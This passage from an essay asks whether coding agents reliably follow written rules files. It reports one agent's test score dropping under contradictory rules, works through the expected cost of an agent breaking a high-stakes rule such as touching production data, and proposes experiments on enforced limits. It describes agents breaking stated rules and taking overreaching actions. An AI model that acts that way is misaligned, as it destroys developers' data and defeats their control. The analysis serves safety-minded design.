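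Another of Dhuri's results suggests that better models won't solve every problem, because even a more obedient model can't follow two rules that contradict each other. The rules file required agents to do exactly what the task specified and also to add idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request, such as a payment, from taking effect twice. The tasks didn't specify these keys, so the two rules conflicted. Three agents left the keys out. Codex added them, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

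The value of the shortcut depends on what a violation would cost. Let *n* be the number of occasions on which an agent could break a rule, *p* the probability that it does so on each, *L* the loss from a violation and *c* the cost of an enforced limit. If the limit works, it is worth setting up when

*n* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent has 1,000 occasions a year to follow an indentation rule and breaks it 1% of the time. If each correction takes a minute, the developer loses ten minutes a year. Setting up an enforced limit would take two hours, so it is sensible to rely on the written instruction.

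Now suppose that touching production would destroy orders worth $200,000, that the two hours cost $200, and that the agent breaks this rule on one occasion in 10,000. The chance of at least one violation in the year is about 9.5%, and the expected loss is about $19,000. The written rule would be cheaper only if the agent broke it on fewer than about one occasion in a million. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats occasions as independent, but the example shows how an agent can be reliable on average and still not reliable enough for one rule.

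Better models will reduce *p*, but people may also give them more work and wider access. If a new model breaks a rule a tenth as often and the developer gives it ten times as many chances to do so, the expected number of violations stays the same. The belief may also do more harm as it becomes more accurate, since people check a system less when it rarely fails.

### Evidence that could settle the question

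In June 2026, the study protocol *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* still listed two open questions, how faithfully programming agents follow written configuration and whether a prohibition works better than a preference. The case for the shortcut would be stronger if successive models broke high-stakes rules less often in long sessions that gave them a reason to break them, and if the violation rate fell faster than the number of occasions for violations grew. Tests alone could hardly establish the rate in the example, because showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a violation.

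Treating a written rule as configuration would also be fairly harmless if people made exceptions for their most valuable data. Researchers could ask developers how often they expect an agent to break a written rule, then check whether those who answered "never" had still withheld the production password from the agent.

Justifying an effort to correct the belief would require a randomised experiment that measures behaviour. Researchers could teach half the participants what happens to a stated rule inside an agent, then have everyone prepare an agent for a risky job using both an instructions field and real permissions. The lesson would have worked if the people who received it set more limits that decided in advance what the agent could do, and if agents completed fewer overreaching actions as a result. If those people explained the difference correctly but still chose "ask" and approved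 the requests, the product's default settings would have to provide the remedy.
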